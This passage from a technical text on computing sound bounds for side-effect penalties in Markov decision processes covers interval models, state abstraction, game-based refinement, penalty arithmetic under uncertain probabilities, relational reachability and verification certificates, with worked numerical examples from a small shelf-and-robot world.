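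For discounted problems, speed may matter more than the stopping rule, because the γ^k rule gives a sufficient number of sweeps in advance. Mathiesen and colleagues timed 200 pessimistic sweeps on 35 models. On the largest, with tens of millions of transitions, PRISM took 1,235 seconds, while IntervalMDP.jl took 372 seconds on a CPU and 30 seconds on a GPU. At the GPU speed, the 1,149 sweeps needed at γ_r = 0.996 would take about three minutes per target. However, IntervalMDP.jl ran out of memory when Meggendorfer and colleagues tried to load their interval models, possibly because it stores every transition explicitly.

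Anyone who needs an undiscounted bound can test a tool on the five-state chain from the section on undiscounted reachability, where the true reachability probability is 0.75. Entering each transition probability as both the lower and the upper limit turns the chain into an interval model with the same answer. If the tool returns an optimistic value of about 0.725, it has stopped too early, and its optimistic values are not safe as upper bounds.

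## Bounds from a smaller abstract model

Every sweep so far has updated all the states of the model. If many states behave alike, a program can instead group them into blocks and sweep a smaller model, called an abstraction, whose states are the blocks. A sound abstraction gives each block a lower and an upper bound that hold for every state in it.

In what follows, p(B|x,a) is the total probability that action a takes the agent from state x into block B.

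### Exact grouping

Adding a lamp to the shelf world gives a model with six states. The lamp works until the robot takes the action "knock", which breaks the lamp permanently and leaves the object where it is. For an auxiliary reward that depends only on the object, three blocks are enough, because the lamp affects neither the reward nor what happens to the object.

Two states can share a block if they have the same reward and, for every action a and every block B, the same p(B|x,a). Such states are bisimilar, and a partition is homogeneous if this condition holds for every pair of states that share a block. Grouping bisimilar states preserves the values because entries that are equal within each block before a sweep are also equal after it. If the vector starts at 0, the entries within each block are therefore equal after every sweep, and so are the exact values.

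*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that finds the coarsest homogeneous refinement of any starting partition. For reachability, the program can start with two blocks, the target and everything else. It then splits any block whose members have different probabilities of moving into some block, and repeats this until no such block remains.

If the target is "object on the shelf, lamp working" and an unavailable action is treated as waiting, the states again form three blocks, but different ones: the target, the state with the object on the floor and a working lamp, and a block of the four states from which the target is unreachable.

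### Approximate grouping

Suppose the object can lie on a rug or on tiles. Lifting succeeds with probability 0.8 from the rug and 0.7 from the tiles. In this variant, a failed lift never breaks the object but may leave it in either place. Exact grouping has to treat the two places as separate states.

Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, merge such states anyway. For each action and each next block, they record the smallest and largest probability among the members. The result is an interval MDP, which the program solves with pessimistic and optimistic sweeps. Here "lift" leads to Shelf with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 and otherwise stays in the floor block. At γ_r = 0.9, the two values are

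v = 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3v), so v = 0.63/0.73 = 0.8630…

v = 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2v), so v = 0.72/0.82 = 0.8780…

The reachability of Shelf is therefore between 0.8630 and 0.8781 from both places, wherever the failed lifts leave the object.

The bounds hold for the original model because the soundness argument for interval MDPs only requires each state's own block probabilities to lie within the intervals. They hold even though the original model is generally not one of the models that the intervals describe, since its probabilities depend on which state in the block the agent is in.

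One ordinary update in the original model then distinguishes the block's members. Using the block's bounds for the next state, it gives 0.8630 to 0.8671 for the tiles and 0.8753 to 0.8781 for the rug. The program needs this extra update only for the states that the penalty compares.

A simpler abstraction would give the whole block the average success probability, 0.75. The resulting value, 0.871, is not a bound by itself. *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (2012) bounds the error by the largest change in value during one sweep of the original model, divided by 1−γ, which here gives 0.059. This bound is much looser than the interval result and requires a full sweep of the original model.

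#### How much difference to allow

Dean and colleagues call a partition ε-homogeneous if rewards and block probabilities differ by at most ε within each block. The rug and the tiles can share a block at ε = 0.1 but not at 0.05. Deciding whether an ε-homogeneous partition of a given size exists is NP-complete when the model is given as a compact description and the smallest such partition is not too large. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, show that finding the smallest ε-equivalent model is NP-hard even when the model is given as a table.

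Programs therefore use heuristics to split blocks. Dean and colleagues' method never produces more blocks than the exact partition has, but raising ε can increase the number of blocks. They tested the method only on what they call toy problems.

A small ε doesn't guarantee narrow bounds, because many small differences can add up. Suppose one state leads to each of 100 blocks with probability 0.01, and another leads to each of 50 of these blocks with probability 0.02. The two states' probabilities differ by only 0.01 for each block. But the first state enters the group of 50 blocks with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1, which matters if only those blocks can reach the target. Even-Dar and Mansour recommend measuring the sum of the differences instead of the largest one.

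### Game-based abstraction

Intervals can lose information that matters to the agent. Suppose the robot has a claw that lifts the object with probability 0.9 from the tiles and 0.1 from the rug, and a suction cup that lifts it with probability 0.1 from the tiles and 0.9 from the rug. A failed lift leaves the object on the floor. In the interval model, each tool has a success probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so the worst case is 0.1 for either tool. At γ_r = 0.9, the bounds are 0.473 and 0.891. The exact value is 0.890 from both places, because the robot can see where the object lies and choose the right tool.

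Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this loss with a two-player game. In each block, one player picks the original state that the block stands for. The other player, the agent, then picks an action available in that state. With discounting, the updates are

(G⁻v)(B) = γ_r min_{x∈B} max_a Σ_C p(C|x,a) v(C),

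(G⁺v)(B) = γ_r max_{x∈B} max_a Σ_C p(C|x,a) v(C),

where the target's entry stays at 1. For the lower bound the players have opposite goals, and for the upper bound they have the same one. In the example with two tools, the agent chooses the tool after learning the surface, so both bounds equal 0.890.

For the same partition, game bounds are never looser than interval bounds, because the agent chooses with more information and the other player can use only distributions that some member of the block has. However, the game is a larger abstract model. An interval model stores one interval per action and next block, while the game stores every distinct set of choices among the block's members. States with identical choices at block level share one entry, so if all members differ, the game has as many entries as the original model has states.

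Letting a single player make both kinds of choice would be simpler, but *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) calls the resulting bounds very loose and unsatisfactory. In an example from Kattenbelt and colleagues, the minimum probability of reaching a target is 0.15. The game gives bounds of 0 and 0.5, while the single-player model gives only 0 and 1.

The original method computes undiscounted reachability. Its program approaches both bounds from below, so the upper bound it prints may be too low. For the upper bound, the two players share a goal, so the program can instead use interval iteration, as for an ordinary MDP. With discounting, starting G⁻ at 0 and G⁺ at 1 gives sound bounds after any number of sweeps.

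### Blocks that mix distances

Merging neighbouring squares to shrink a gridworld often makes the lower bound trivial. In the corridor of 21 squares with the target at square 1, suppose we merge the other 20 into one block. The agent reaches the target in one step from square 2 but stays in the block from every other square in it. The opposing player can keep picking one of those other squares, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is 0.9 at γ_r = 0.9. Merging only squares 2 and 3 has the same effect.

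In the interval version, the probability of entering the target's block lies between 0 and 1, so grouping states can produce intervals that include zero even if the original probabilities are exact. Bahmani and colleagues describe the same step for continuous systems, where a designer divides the state space into regions and bounds the transition probabilities between them.

Magnifying-lens abstraction gives better bounds for the corridor. As Kattenbelt and colleagues describe it, the program sweeps the individual states of one region at a time, then keeps only the region's smallest and largest values. With squares 2–11 and 12–21 as regions, the lower bounds are 0.348 and 0.121, which match the values of the farthest square in each region. The upper bounds are 0.9 and 0.81.

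Magnifying lens abstraction still updates every state, so it mainly saves memory. On a network model with 26,121 states, it used 131 regions of up to 1,005 states, while game-based abstraction needed 699 blocks. *Magnifying Lens Abstraction for Stochastic Games with Discounted and Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) extends the method to discounted values.

### The refinement loop

A program can start with very few blocks and split them only where the bounds are too far apart:

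1. Make one block for the target, one for the states that cannot reach it, and one for all the others.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound for every block.
3. Stop if the gap is small enough at the states of interest.
4. Find the block that contributes most to this gap and split it. Give the new blocks the old block's bounds as starting values and return to step 2.

To measure a block's contribution, the program updates the block from the upper vector U twice, once with its best member and once with its worst. It then multiplies the difference between the two results by the expected discounted number of visits to the block in runs where every block stands for its worst member. In the rug and tiles example, the two updates give 0.8781 and 0.8671, and the number of visits is 1/0.73 = 1.37. The product is 0.015, which is the whole gap.

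Kattenbelt and colleagues split many blocks in each round. Their strategy-based rule compares the original states picked for the lower bound with those picked for the upper bound, and splits a block if they differ. The rule relies on the fact that the bounds can differ only if the two strategies differ in some block, as does *MeGARA* (2014), a method for continuous-time models. The value-based rule considers all states that attain either bound, so it doesn't separate states merely because of a tie. Suppose the floor has 100 places, and a lift succeeds with probability 0.8 at 99 of them and 0.7 at the other. The value-based rule separates the place with probability 0.7 and leaves the other 99 together.

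Splitting a block never loosens the exact bounds of the game. In a finite model the loop must end, at worst with every state in its own block. The loop also never separates bisimilar states if the starting partition kept them together.

The table gives results for the largest version of each model that Kattenbelt and colleagues tested. Refinement continued until the relative gap at the initial state was below 10⁻⁴. It followed the strategy-based rule for FireWire and the value-based rule for the other models.

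| Model | Original states | Final blocks | Refinement | Direct solution in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 2,092,513 | 855 | 3,300 s | 270 s |
| CSMA/CD | 2,221,189 | 3,176 | 3,580 s | 134 s |
| WLAN | 1,295,218 | 3,605 | 4,625 s | 90 s |
| Consensus | 1,257,216 | 4,144 | 34,133 s | 14,956 s |
| FireWire | 84,152 | 7,956 | 833 s | 25 s |

The abstractions are up to 2,400 times smaller than the original models, but solving the original directly was faster in every case. Most of the extra time usually went into building the abstraction from the full model. For Zeroconf, this took 3,287 of the 3,300 seconds, and solving the games took 7. But on the WLAN model, solving the games took 321 seconds, longer than PRISM took to solve the whole problem.

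Storm derives the game from a high-level description instead of building the full model, so it can handle very large and even infinite models. This saving is not available when the explicit model is already in memory. For a single target, these results favour solving such a model directly.

### When every state is a target

Relative reachability makes grouping much harder because every state is a target. If a target y shares block B with other states, the agent must enter B to reach y, so R(x;y) ≤ R(x;B). But the agent may enter B without being able to reach y. In the model with the lamp, suppose we group the states by the object's position and start with the object on the floor and the lamp broken. The Shelf block then has reachability 0.791, but the state with the object on the shelf and the lamp working is unreachable.

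A useful lower bound usually requires y to have a block of its own, and the theorem of Kattenbelt and colleagues assumes that it does. The exception is when every member of y's block B can easily reach y. If the reachability of y is at least q from every member of B, then R(x;y) ≥ q × R(x;B), much as with landmarks. If irreversible damage prevents any member of B from reaching y, q is 0.

Treating the blocks themselves as the targets changes the measure, because it ignores features that the designer left out as irrelevant to the task, and side effects often damage those features. With the object on the shelf and the lamp working, "knock" doesn't change the object's block, so its penalty in the three-block model is 0. In the full model, the agent can no longer reach the three states with a working lamp, whose reachabilities were 1, 0.9 and 0.474. Dividing their sum by the six states gives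 a relative reachability penalty of 0.396.

#### One common grouping or one per target

If every state can be a target, a single grouping that keeps all targets apart puts each state in its own block, which is the original model. The alternative is a new grouping for each target. On an open 10 × 10 grid where moves always succeed, a target in one corner needs only 19 blocks, one for each distance from the target, and the game then gives exact values. For a target in an adjacent corner, the same blocks give a lower bound of 0 from every other square, even after the new target gets its own block. Splitting the blocks until they give exact values for both corners leaves all 100 squares separate.

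Finding the 19 blocks requires a search from the target that already gives every distance, so grouping saves no computation here. Grouping helps more when the designer already knows of symmetries in the model.

Suppose a robot can break any of ten identical vases, one at a time. There are 1,024 arrangements of intact and broken vases. For a given target arrangement, we only need to know how many more vases the robot has to break, or whether it has already broken one that should be intact, so the abstract model has at most 11 blocks. Targets with the same number of broken vases have the same abstract model, so 11 small computations cover all 1,024 targets.

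A common grouping by the number of broken vases also has 11 blocks, but it treats breaking the first vase as equivalent to breaking the second.

| | Common grouping | One grouping per target |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 11 | at most 11 |
| Computations, using symmetry | 11 | 11 |
| Undiscounted relative reachability of breaking one vase | between 0.0009 and 0.9991 | 0.5 |

The correct penalty is 0.5 because half of the arrangements have that vase intact. The common grouping determines the loss for only two targets, the arrangement with no broken vases and the one with ten. For all the others, its bounds allow any loss from 0 to 1.

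If the vases differ slightly, the program can keep one grouping per target and use intervals or games, but it can no longer reuse one target's results for another. Running a separate refinement loop for each target is rarely practical. At 3,300 seconds per target, running the loop for every state in the Zeroconf model would take about 219 years, compared with 18 years for solving each target directly.

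### Reward differences in attainable utility

Attainable utility doesn't have this problem if the designer chooses rewards that depend on only a few features. The program first groups states that agree on all auxiliary rewards, then splits the groups until the transitions match too, so the resulting partition works for every auxiliary reward. In the model with the lamp, three blocks give exact values for any number of rewards that depend only on the object. "Knock" then has a PENALTY of 0, which is correct this time because the designer supplied no reward that depends on the lamp.

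If rewards differ within a block, the game adds r(x,a) inside the maximum over actions. Suppose the shelf yields 1 per step, the tiles 0 and the rug 0.2, with the lifting probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8 from before. At γ = 0.9, V(Shelf) = 10, and the bounds for the floor block are

v = 0.9 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3v), so v = 6.3/0.73 = 8.630…

v = 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2v), so v = 7.4/0.82 = 9.024…

Without the reward on the rug, the upper bound would be 8.781. That reward raises it by only 0.244, because the robot soon gets the object off the floor.

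The same difference matters much more where the agent can stay. If one place on the shelf yields a reward of 1 per step and another yields 0.8, merging them gives bounds of 8 and 10 at γ = 0.9. In general, if the transitions match exactly and the rewards in each block differ by at most ε, the gap between the bounds is at most ε/(1−γ). For ε = 0.2, this limit is 2 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.996.

Abstraction therefore works poorly with the random rewards used by Turner and colleagues. Each state has its own random reward, so exact grouping cannot merge any states. In a block of 100 states, the largest and smallest rewards differ by 0.98 on average. If the agent can stay in such a block, the upper and lower bounds at γ = 0.996 are about 245 apart, out of a possible range of 250.

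## From bounds on values to a bound on the penalty

Sweeps, intervals and blocks all produce a lower and an upper bound on each reachability or auxiliary value. A limit on side effects applies to the penalty, which combines many of these values. If the transition probabilities are known exactly, simple arithmetic turns the bounds on the values into bounds on the penalty. If the probabilities are known only as intervals, the same arithmetic still gives sound bounds, but the upper bound can greatly overstate the penalty.

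### Differences and averages

Krakovna and colleagues write both measures as a weighted sum of f(V(b) − V(x)) over all targets or rewards, where b is the baseline state and x is the agent's state. For either measure, f can replace negative differences with zero (a truncated difference) or take the absolute value.

Suppose V(b) lies between L_b and U_b, and V(x) between L_x and U_x. The difference V(b) − V(x) is largest when V(b) is at its upper end and V(x) at its lower end, which gives these bounds:

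| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated difference | max(L_b − U_x, 0) | max(U_b − L_x, 0) |
| Absolute difference | max(L_b − U_x, L_x − U_b, 0) | max(U_b − L_x, U_x − L_b) |

The weights are never negative, so the weighted sum of the lower ends is a lower bound on the penalty, and the weighted sum of the upper ends is an upper bound. For PENALTY, the Q-values of the action and of doing nothing replace V(x) and V(b).

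Take "place" at γ_r = 0.9 after two sweeps, with the entries of states that cannot reach the target set to 0:

| Target | From Shelf (baseline) | From Floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1 | 0.7848 to 0.8100 | 0.1900 to 0.2152 |
| Floor | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Broken | 0.1629 to 0.8190 | 0.1629 to 0.8190 | 0 to 0.6561 |

Dividing the sums by three puts the relative reachability between 0.063 and 0.291. Two sweeps therefore prove that the penalty for "place" exceeds a limit of 0.05. Proving that the penalty is below 0.10 takes 12 sweeps, nearly all of them needed because of the target Broken. Broken contributes nothing to the exact penalty, since the robot can break the object equally well from both states, but the arithmetic doesn't use that fact.

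Some of this slack is easy to remove. If the agent's state and the baseline state are the same, the penalty is exactly 0 and the program shouldn't compute it from bounds. For Q-values, the program can subtract the transition probabilities before inserting any bounds:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,∅) = r(s,a) − r(s,∅) + γ Σ_z [p(z|s,a) − p(z|s,∅)] V(z).

For the upper end, it uses U(z) where the bracket is positive and L(z) where it is negative, and it swaps them for the lower end. If an action changes the next state only one time in ten, nine tenths of the probability cancels, and the interval for the difference can be ten times narrower. An action with the same effect as waiting, such as walking into a wall, gets a difference of exactly 0 if the rewards are also equal.

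The version of relative reachability that catches delayed effects replaces each reachability with a weighted average of reachabilities along a run in which the agent does nothing. Averaging the lower and upper bounds with the same weights gives lower and upper bounds on this average. If the program cuts the run off after K steps, the missing terms have a total weight of γ^K, so it adds γ^K to the upper bound and nothing to the lower one. At γ = 0.99, this falls below 0.001 after 688 steps. A deterministic run in a finite model eventually repeats a state, and the program can then sum the remaining terms exactly.

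### The ratio PENALTY/SCALE

Dividing the lower end of PENALTY by the upper end of SCALE gives a sound lower bound on the ratio. Dividing the upper end of PENALTY by the lower end of SCALE gives a sound upper bound if the lower end of SCALE is positive.

With the random reward from the section on discounted values, three sweeps put Q(Shelf,place) between 7.161 and 8.475 and Q(Shelf,wait) between 7.687 and 9. PENALTY is then at most 9 − 7.161 = 1.839, and the ratio is at most 1.839/7.687, which is less than 0.240. The exact ratio is 0.075.

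This upper bound is looser than necessary because Q(Shelf,wait) appears in both PENALTY and SCALE, and the division uses 9 for it in PENALTY but 7.687 in SCALE. With a single auxiliary reward, the ratio equals |Q(s,a)/Q(s,∅) − 1|, and the same intervals give an upper bound of 0.205.

With several rewards, it is easier to test a limit t directly. Since SCALE is positive, the ratio is at most t exactly when the sum of |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)| − t × Q_i(s,∅) over all rewards is at most 0. For t up to 1, the largest possible contribution of one reward is

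max(U_a − (1+t) L_∅, (1−t) U_∅ − L_a),

where the subscripts mark the bounds on the two Q-values. At t = 0.22 this is −0.141 in the example, so the action provably meets a limit of 0.22, although the simple division gave 0.240.

An action that ends the episode is a useful check on an implementation. Turner and colleagues point out that all its auxiliary Q-values are 0, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the ratio is exactly 1. The direct test gives 1 even with wide intervals, while simple division with the bounds above would give a range from 0.854 to 1.171.

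Turner and colleagues also allow SCALE to be the penalty of some mild action. The lower bound on that penalty is 0 until the sweeps separate at least one pair of Q-values, so until then the ratio has no finite upper bound.

### How precise the values must be

If the bounds on every value are at most w apart, the bounds on each difference are at most 2w apart, and so are the bounds on the average difference. Bounding relative reachability to within 0.01 therefore requires value bounds that are at most 0.005 apart. At γ_r = 0.996, this takes 1,322 sweeps per target, compared with 1,149 for value bounds 0.01 apart.

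To decide whether an action meets a limit, the values only need to be precise enough to separate the action's penalty from the limit. The exact penalty of "place" is 0.0696, which is 0.0196 above the limit of 0.05, so gaps of less than 0.0098 are always enough to prove the violation. The two sweeps above proved it with much wider gaps because the errors happened to be in the values for a target that didn't matter.

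For the ratio, the size of the auxiliary values matters too. Let q be the average upper bound on the do-nothing Q-values and ρ the upper bound on the ratio. The two ends of the ratio are then at most

(2 + ρ) × w/q

apart. Suppose γ = 0.996, q = 125 and ρ = 0.2. A precision of 0.01 then allows gaps of 0.568 in the Q-values, which takes at most 1,519 sweeps. Requiring gaps of 0.01 in the values themselves would take 2,527 sweeps and give precision that the ratio doesn't need.

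### Random outcomes

For "drop" at γ_r = 0.9, the average of the penalties was 0.126, while the penalty of the average reachabilities was 0.096. A limit of 0.10 therefore forbids the action under the first reading but allows it under the second.

The average of the penalties is at least the penalty of the averages, because the truncated difference and the absolute difference are both convex. An upper bound on the average of the penalties is therefore also an upper bound on the penalty of the averages. Lower bounds carry over only from the penalty of the averages to the average of the penalties.

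An agent trained with Krakovna and colleagues' penalty faces the average of the penalties for the possible outcomes, whereas PENALTY takes the difference between Q-values, which are already averaged over outcomes. PENALTY can therefore miss damage completely. For example, with γ = 0.9 and the auxiliary reward of 1 for each step that begins with the object on the floor, waiting while the object is on the shelf has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the robot can still place it on the floor one step later. Dropping the object, which breaks it one time in ten, has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. The contribution to PENALTY is 0, whereas averaging the absolute differences for each outcome would give 1.62.

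To bound the average penalty, the program bounds the penalty of each possible next state and averages the results. If the outcome probabilities are uncertain, it finds the worst distribution by applying the sorting procedure for interval MDPs to the upper bounds on the penalties instead of the values.

If doing nothing also has random outcomes, the average penalty depends on how those outcomes are paired with the outcomes of the agent's action. Suppose the wind knocks over a vase with probability ½, whatever the agent does. If the agent's state and the baseline state are drawn independently, then a quarter of the time the vase is broken in the agent's state but not in the baseline state, so even waiting gets a positive average penalty. If both states share the same wind, the penalty for waiting is 0. An MDP gives the outcome probabilities for each action separately, so it doesn't determine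 the pairing. Anyone who reports a bound on the average penalty should state which pairing it assumes.

### One unknown model for both states

Suppose "lift" has the intervals used earlier: 0.7 to 0.9 for Shelf, 0.05 to 0.15 for Floor and 0.05 to 0.2 for Broken. Pessimistic and optimistic sweeps give the following bounds for "place" against "wait" at γ_r = 0.9. The last column shows the largest loss under any single model within the intervals.

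| Target | From Shelf | From Floor | Upper bound on loss | Largest loss in one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1 | 0.6923 to 0.8482 | 0.3077 | 0.3077 |
| Floor | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken | 0.4056 to 0.5697 | 0.3896 to 0.5922 | 0.1801 | 0.0160 |

For Broken, the calculation subtracts 0.3896 from 0.5697. The 0.3896 is computed from a model where lifting breaks the object 5% of the time, and the 0.5697 from a model where it does so 20% of the time, but the same gripper can't have both breakage rates.

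From the shelf, the quickest way to break the object begins with a drop, whose probabilities are known. The drop breaks the object with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it on the floor, so every model satisfies

R(Shelf;Broken) = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × R(Floor;Broken)) = 0.09 + 0.81 × R(Floor;Broken).

The loss is therefore 0.09 − 0.19 × R(Floor;Broken), or 0 if this is negative. It is largest, at 0.0160, when R(Floor;Broken) is smallest.

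Separate bounds give an upper bound of 0.163 on the penalty. The true maximum is 0.103, which occurs when lifting breaks the object 20% of the time. In that model, Broken contributes no loss.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, found the same problem when comparing policies. They want to replace a policy already in use only if the new one is at least as good in every possible model. In one of their examples, the two policies differ in a step whose outcome is known and then pass through the same uncertain state. The new policy is better by exactly 1 in every model, but a comparison of separate bounds rejects it because it earns −9 in its worst model and the old policy earns 10 in its best.

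Comparing the policies within one model is much harder than bounding each separately. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the model with the worst difference is NP-hard even when both policies are fixed and the probabilities for each state and action vary independently (rectangularity). This independence makes ordinary pessimistic values easy to compute, but it isn't enough to make differences easy. The theorem doesn't settle the complexity of relative reachability, because it concerns fixed policies, while a loss compares two optimal values.

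They also identify an easy case, in which the transitions that the old policy uses are known exactly. The old policy then has the same value in every model, and only the new policy needs a worst case. The corresponding condition here is that R(b;y) doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities. It holds for the targets Shelf and Floor, so their separate bounds on the loss are exact. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm treats the old policy's transitions as exact even when they aren't. They report good results with it, but the differences it computes are not sound bounds.

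### Tightening the bound

The relation for Broken shows how to use a shared model without searching through all models. The program replaces R(b;y) with its Bellman update and collects the terms that contain R(x;y) before inserting bounds. This works well if the baseline state's actions have known outcomes and lead to the agent's state. The program can leave out actions that keep the agent in the baseline state, because delay never improves discounted reachability.

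The earlier bound that uses the baseline state as a landmark, (1 − R(x;b)) × R(b;y), also holds in every single model but is weaker. For Broken, it gives 0.3077 × 0.5697, or 0.176, which is only slightly better than 0.1801.

The program can also split the intervals. Suppose it cuts the interval for breakage at 0.1 and solves two interval models, one with breakage between 0.05 and 0.1 and the other with breakage between 0.1 and 0.2. Every possible model belongs to at least one of them, so the larger of the two upper bounds on the penalty is sound.

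| Method | Upper bound on the penalty of "place" |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds | 0.163 |
| One cut, at 0.1 | 0.135 |
| Two cuts, at 0.1 and 0.15 | 0.114 |
| Relation for Broken | 0.108 |
| Relation and one cut at 0.1 | 0.103 |

The relation alone leaves the bound above the true maximum because it still adds the worst losses for Shelf and Broken, which occur in different models. After the cut, only one of these losses can be large in each part.

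Splitting takes a lot of computation when many actions are uncertain. Cutting one interval in two in each of 20 independent mechanisms gives about a million models, each of which needs a full set of sweeps. It is better to start with the actions whose distributions differ most between the two sides of a difference. In the example, that action is "lift", which has a breakage probability of 0.2 on one side and 0.05 on the other.

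Parametric model checking keeps the unknown probabilities as symbols. Let s, f and b now stand for the probabilities that "lift" leads to Shelf, Floor and Broken. Solving the equations once gives

R(Floor;Shelf) = 0.9s / (1 − 0.9f),

R(Floor;Broken) = (0.081s + 0.9b) / (1 − 0.729s − 0.9f).

The penalty is then a formula in s, f and b, and the remaining task is to find its maximum over the permitted values. Testing many values isn't enough for a sound upper bound, because the penalty may be higher somewhere between them. The formulas also rely on the same actions being optimal for all permitted values, as they are here. In general, the program has to divide the permitted values into regions with different optimal policies, and the formulas can become very long.

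The advantage is that symbols can express connections that intervals lose, such as the shared friction in the earlier example with two slides.

More data also reduces the overstatement because it narrows the intervals, so the models used by the two sides can differ less. After 31,985 lifts with observed frequencies of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, separate bounds exceed the true maximum by 0.009 instead of 0.060.

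### What relational reachability solves

Work on comparing reachability probabilities addresses a related problem. In *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) take an MDP with known probabilities and ask whether some choice of policies makes a weighted sum of reachability probabilities satisfy a condition. For example, they can check whether some policy reaches a target from one state with a probability at least 0.1 higher than from another. Such questions arise in security, where a program's running time shouldn't reveal a secret key.

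Their algorithm has four steps:

1. List every combination of a start state and a policy that appears in the sum.
2. For each combination, extend the model so that it records which targets the agent has visited, and give a reward equal to a target's weight on the first visit.
3. Bound the largest and, if necessary, the smallest expected total reward.
4. Add up the bounds and compare them with the required number. The answer is true, false or inconclusive.

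The algorithm is sound only if the bounds in step 3 are sound. Storm returned a single value with a stated relative error of 10⁻⁶, so Gerlach and colleagues extended it in both directions to form an interval before comparing. Their program handled one model with about a million states in 5 to 6 seconds, but reached its one-hour time limit on another with 359,403 states and many cycles.

How hard the problem is depends on whether the policies may use memory:

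| Question | Any policy | Deterministic policies without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of any number of probabilities | PSPACE-hard, at most exponential time | strongly NP-complete |
| Are two probabilities equal? | polynomial time | strongly NP-complete |
| Is one larger, with separate policies? | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Is one larger, with one policy and two start states? | polynomial time | in NP |

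The exponential complexity in the first row comes from recording which targets have been visited, and it disappears if each probability has its own policy. Relative reachability has this form, since the agent may use a different policy for every target.

In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) extend the method to states that the agent must visit infinitely often and to several comparisons at once. For reachability, the running time is still exponential only in the number of different target sets, unless a condition requires two values to differ by more than a given amount. With such conditions, the problem is NP-complete even if all the probabilities share one absorbing target.

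Neither paper solves the shared-model problem. A loss compares the best policy from the baseline state b with the best policy from the agent's state x. The loss exceeds q when some policy from b beats every policy from x by more than q. Both papers exclude this combination of "some" and "every". With known probabilities, the exclusion doesn't matter, because a program can compute the two maxima separately and subtract them. With one unknown model, it can't compute them separately, because the same probabilities must apply to both states, and the best policy from each state can depend on those probabilities.

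The difficulty remains even when the policy is fixed. In the longer paper, Gerlach and colleagues explain how to turn a model with interval probabilities and no actions into an MDP whose policy chooses the probabilities. Their method covers only policies with memory, which can choose new probabilities at every step, whereas a single fixed model corresponds to a policy without memory. The method also relies on the policy's ability to remember where it started, which lets it behave as a separate policy for each start state.

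In the shelf world, that memory brings back the original overstatement. Suppose the robot always drops the object from the shelf and lifts it from the floor, and a 0.1 chance per step of entering a dead end represents discounting. An environment with memory can use 20% breakage if the run started on the shelf and 5% if it started on the floor. The largest difference is then 0.180, the same as with separate bounds, compared with 0.016 without memory.

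### Deciding whether an action meets the limit

Let P_L and P_U be sound bounds on the penalty and t the limit. If P_U ≤ t, the action is certified below the limit, which here includes being exactly at it. If P_L > t, it is certified above. Otherwise it is undecided. For "place" with the intervals for "lift", the separate bounds are 0.050 and 0.163, and the penalty in a single model lies between 0.055 and 0.103. Different limits therefore lead to different verdicts:

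| Limit | Verdict from separate bounds | Penalty in the possible models | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | certified above | above in all | nothing needed |
| 0.08 | undecided | above in some, below in others | data |
| 0.12 | undecided | below in all | a relation or a split |
| 0.17 | certified below | below in all | nothing needed |

An undecided result should count as a failure until further work resolves it. If penalties must not exceed t, the agent should take only actions whose penalties are certified to be below t. As long as the agent's state and the baseline state share the same random outcomes, waiting has a penalty of 0, so the agent always has at least one permitted action.

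The program can find out what would resolve an undecided case by testing the possible causes in order of cost:

1. **Sweeps.** The extra vectors from the section on interval models limit how far each bound can still move. If P_L and P_U would remain on opposite sides of t even after those movements, further sweeps are useless. Otherwise the program should continue with the targets whose loss intervals are widest. In a model with exact probabilities and no blocks, sweeping eventually decides every discounted case except a penalty exactly equal to t.

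2. **Blocks.** If the program uses an abstraction, it can set every uncertain probability to its estimate and solve the abstract model again. Any gap that remains after enough sweeps comes from the blocks or from the arithmetic. One update in the original model at the agent's state and the baseline state may close it. If not, the program should split the blocks that contribute most to the widest losses.

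3. **The shared model.** The program picks a few models within the intervals, such as the worst one for each target, and bounds the penalty in each. If one is certified above t and another below, no amount of computation can decide the case for all models. If all of them fall on the same side, the separate bounds may be overstating the range, so relations and splits are worth trying.

4. **Data.** To choose which action to test, the program can narrow one action's intervals at a time, as if new trials had confirmed the current estimates, and recompute the bounds. The action whose intervals matter most deserves the next trials.

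These remedies can depend on one another. The 31,985 lifts mentioned above would lower the separate upper bound to 0.082, which leaves "place" undecided at the limit of 0.08. Adding the relation for Broken lowers the bound to 0.074, which certifies "place" as below the limit with the same 99% confidence as the intervals.

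## Checking the bounds independently

A verdict such as "certified below 0.12" depends on a long computation, and a program can return wrong bounds even if its method is sound. A reviewer could repeat the computation with another tool, but checking a certificate usually takes less work. A certificate is data that lets a short, separate program confirm the bounds without repeating the computation.

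### What can go wrong in a sound computation

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four sources of error in model checkers: programming errors, unnoticed unsoundness in algorithms or shortcuts, rounding, and faults in external software such as linear programming solvers.

Some of these errors are hard to find by testing. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports an omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration that affects only one of the 78 models in the public benchmark collection. It also reports that a version of interval iteration for expected rewards in the model checker mcsta diverges on some inputs.

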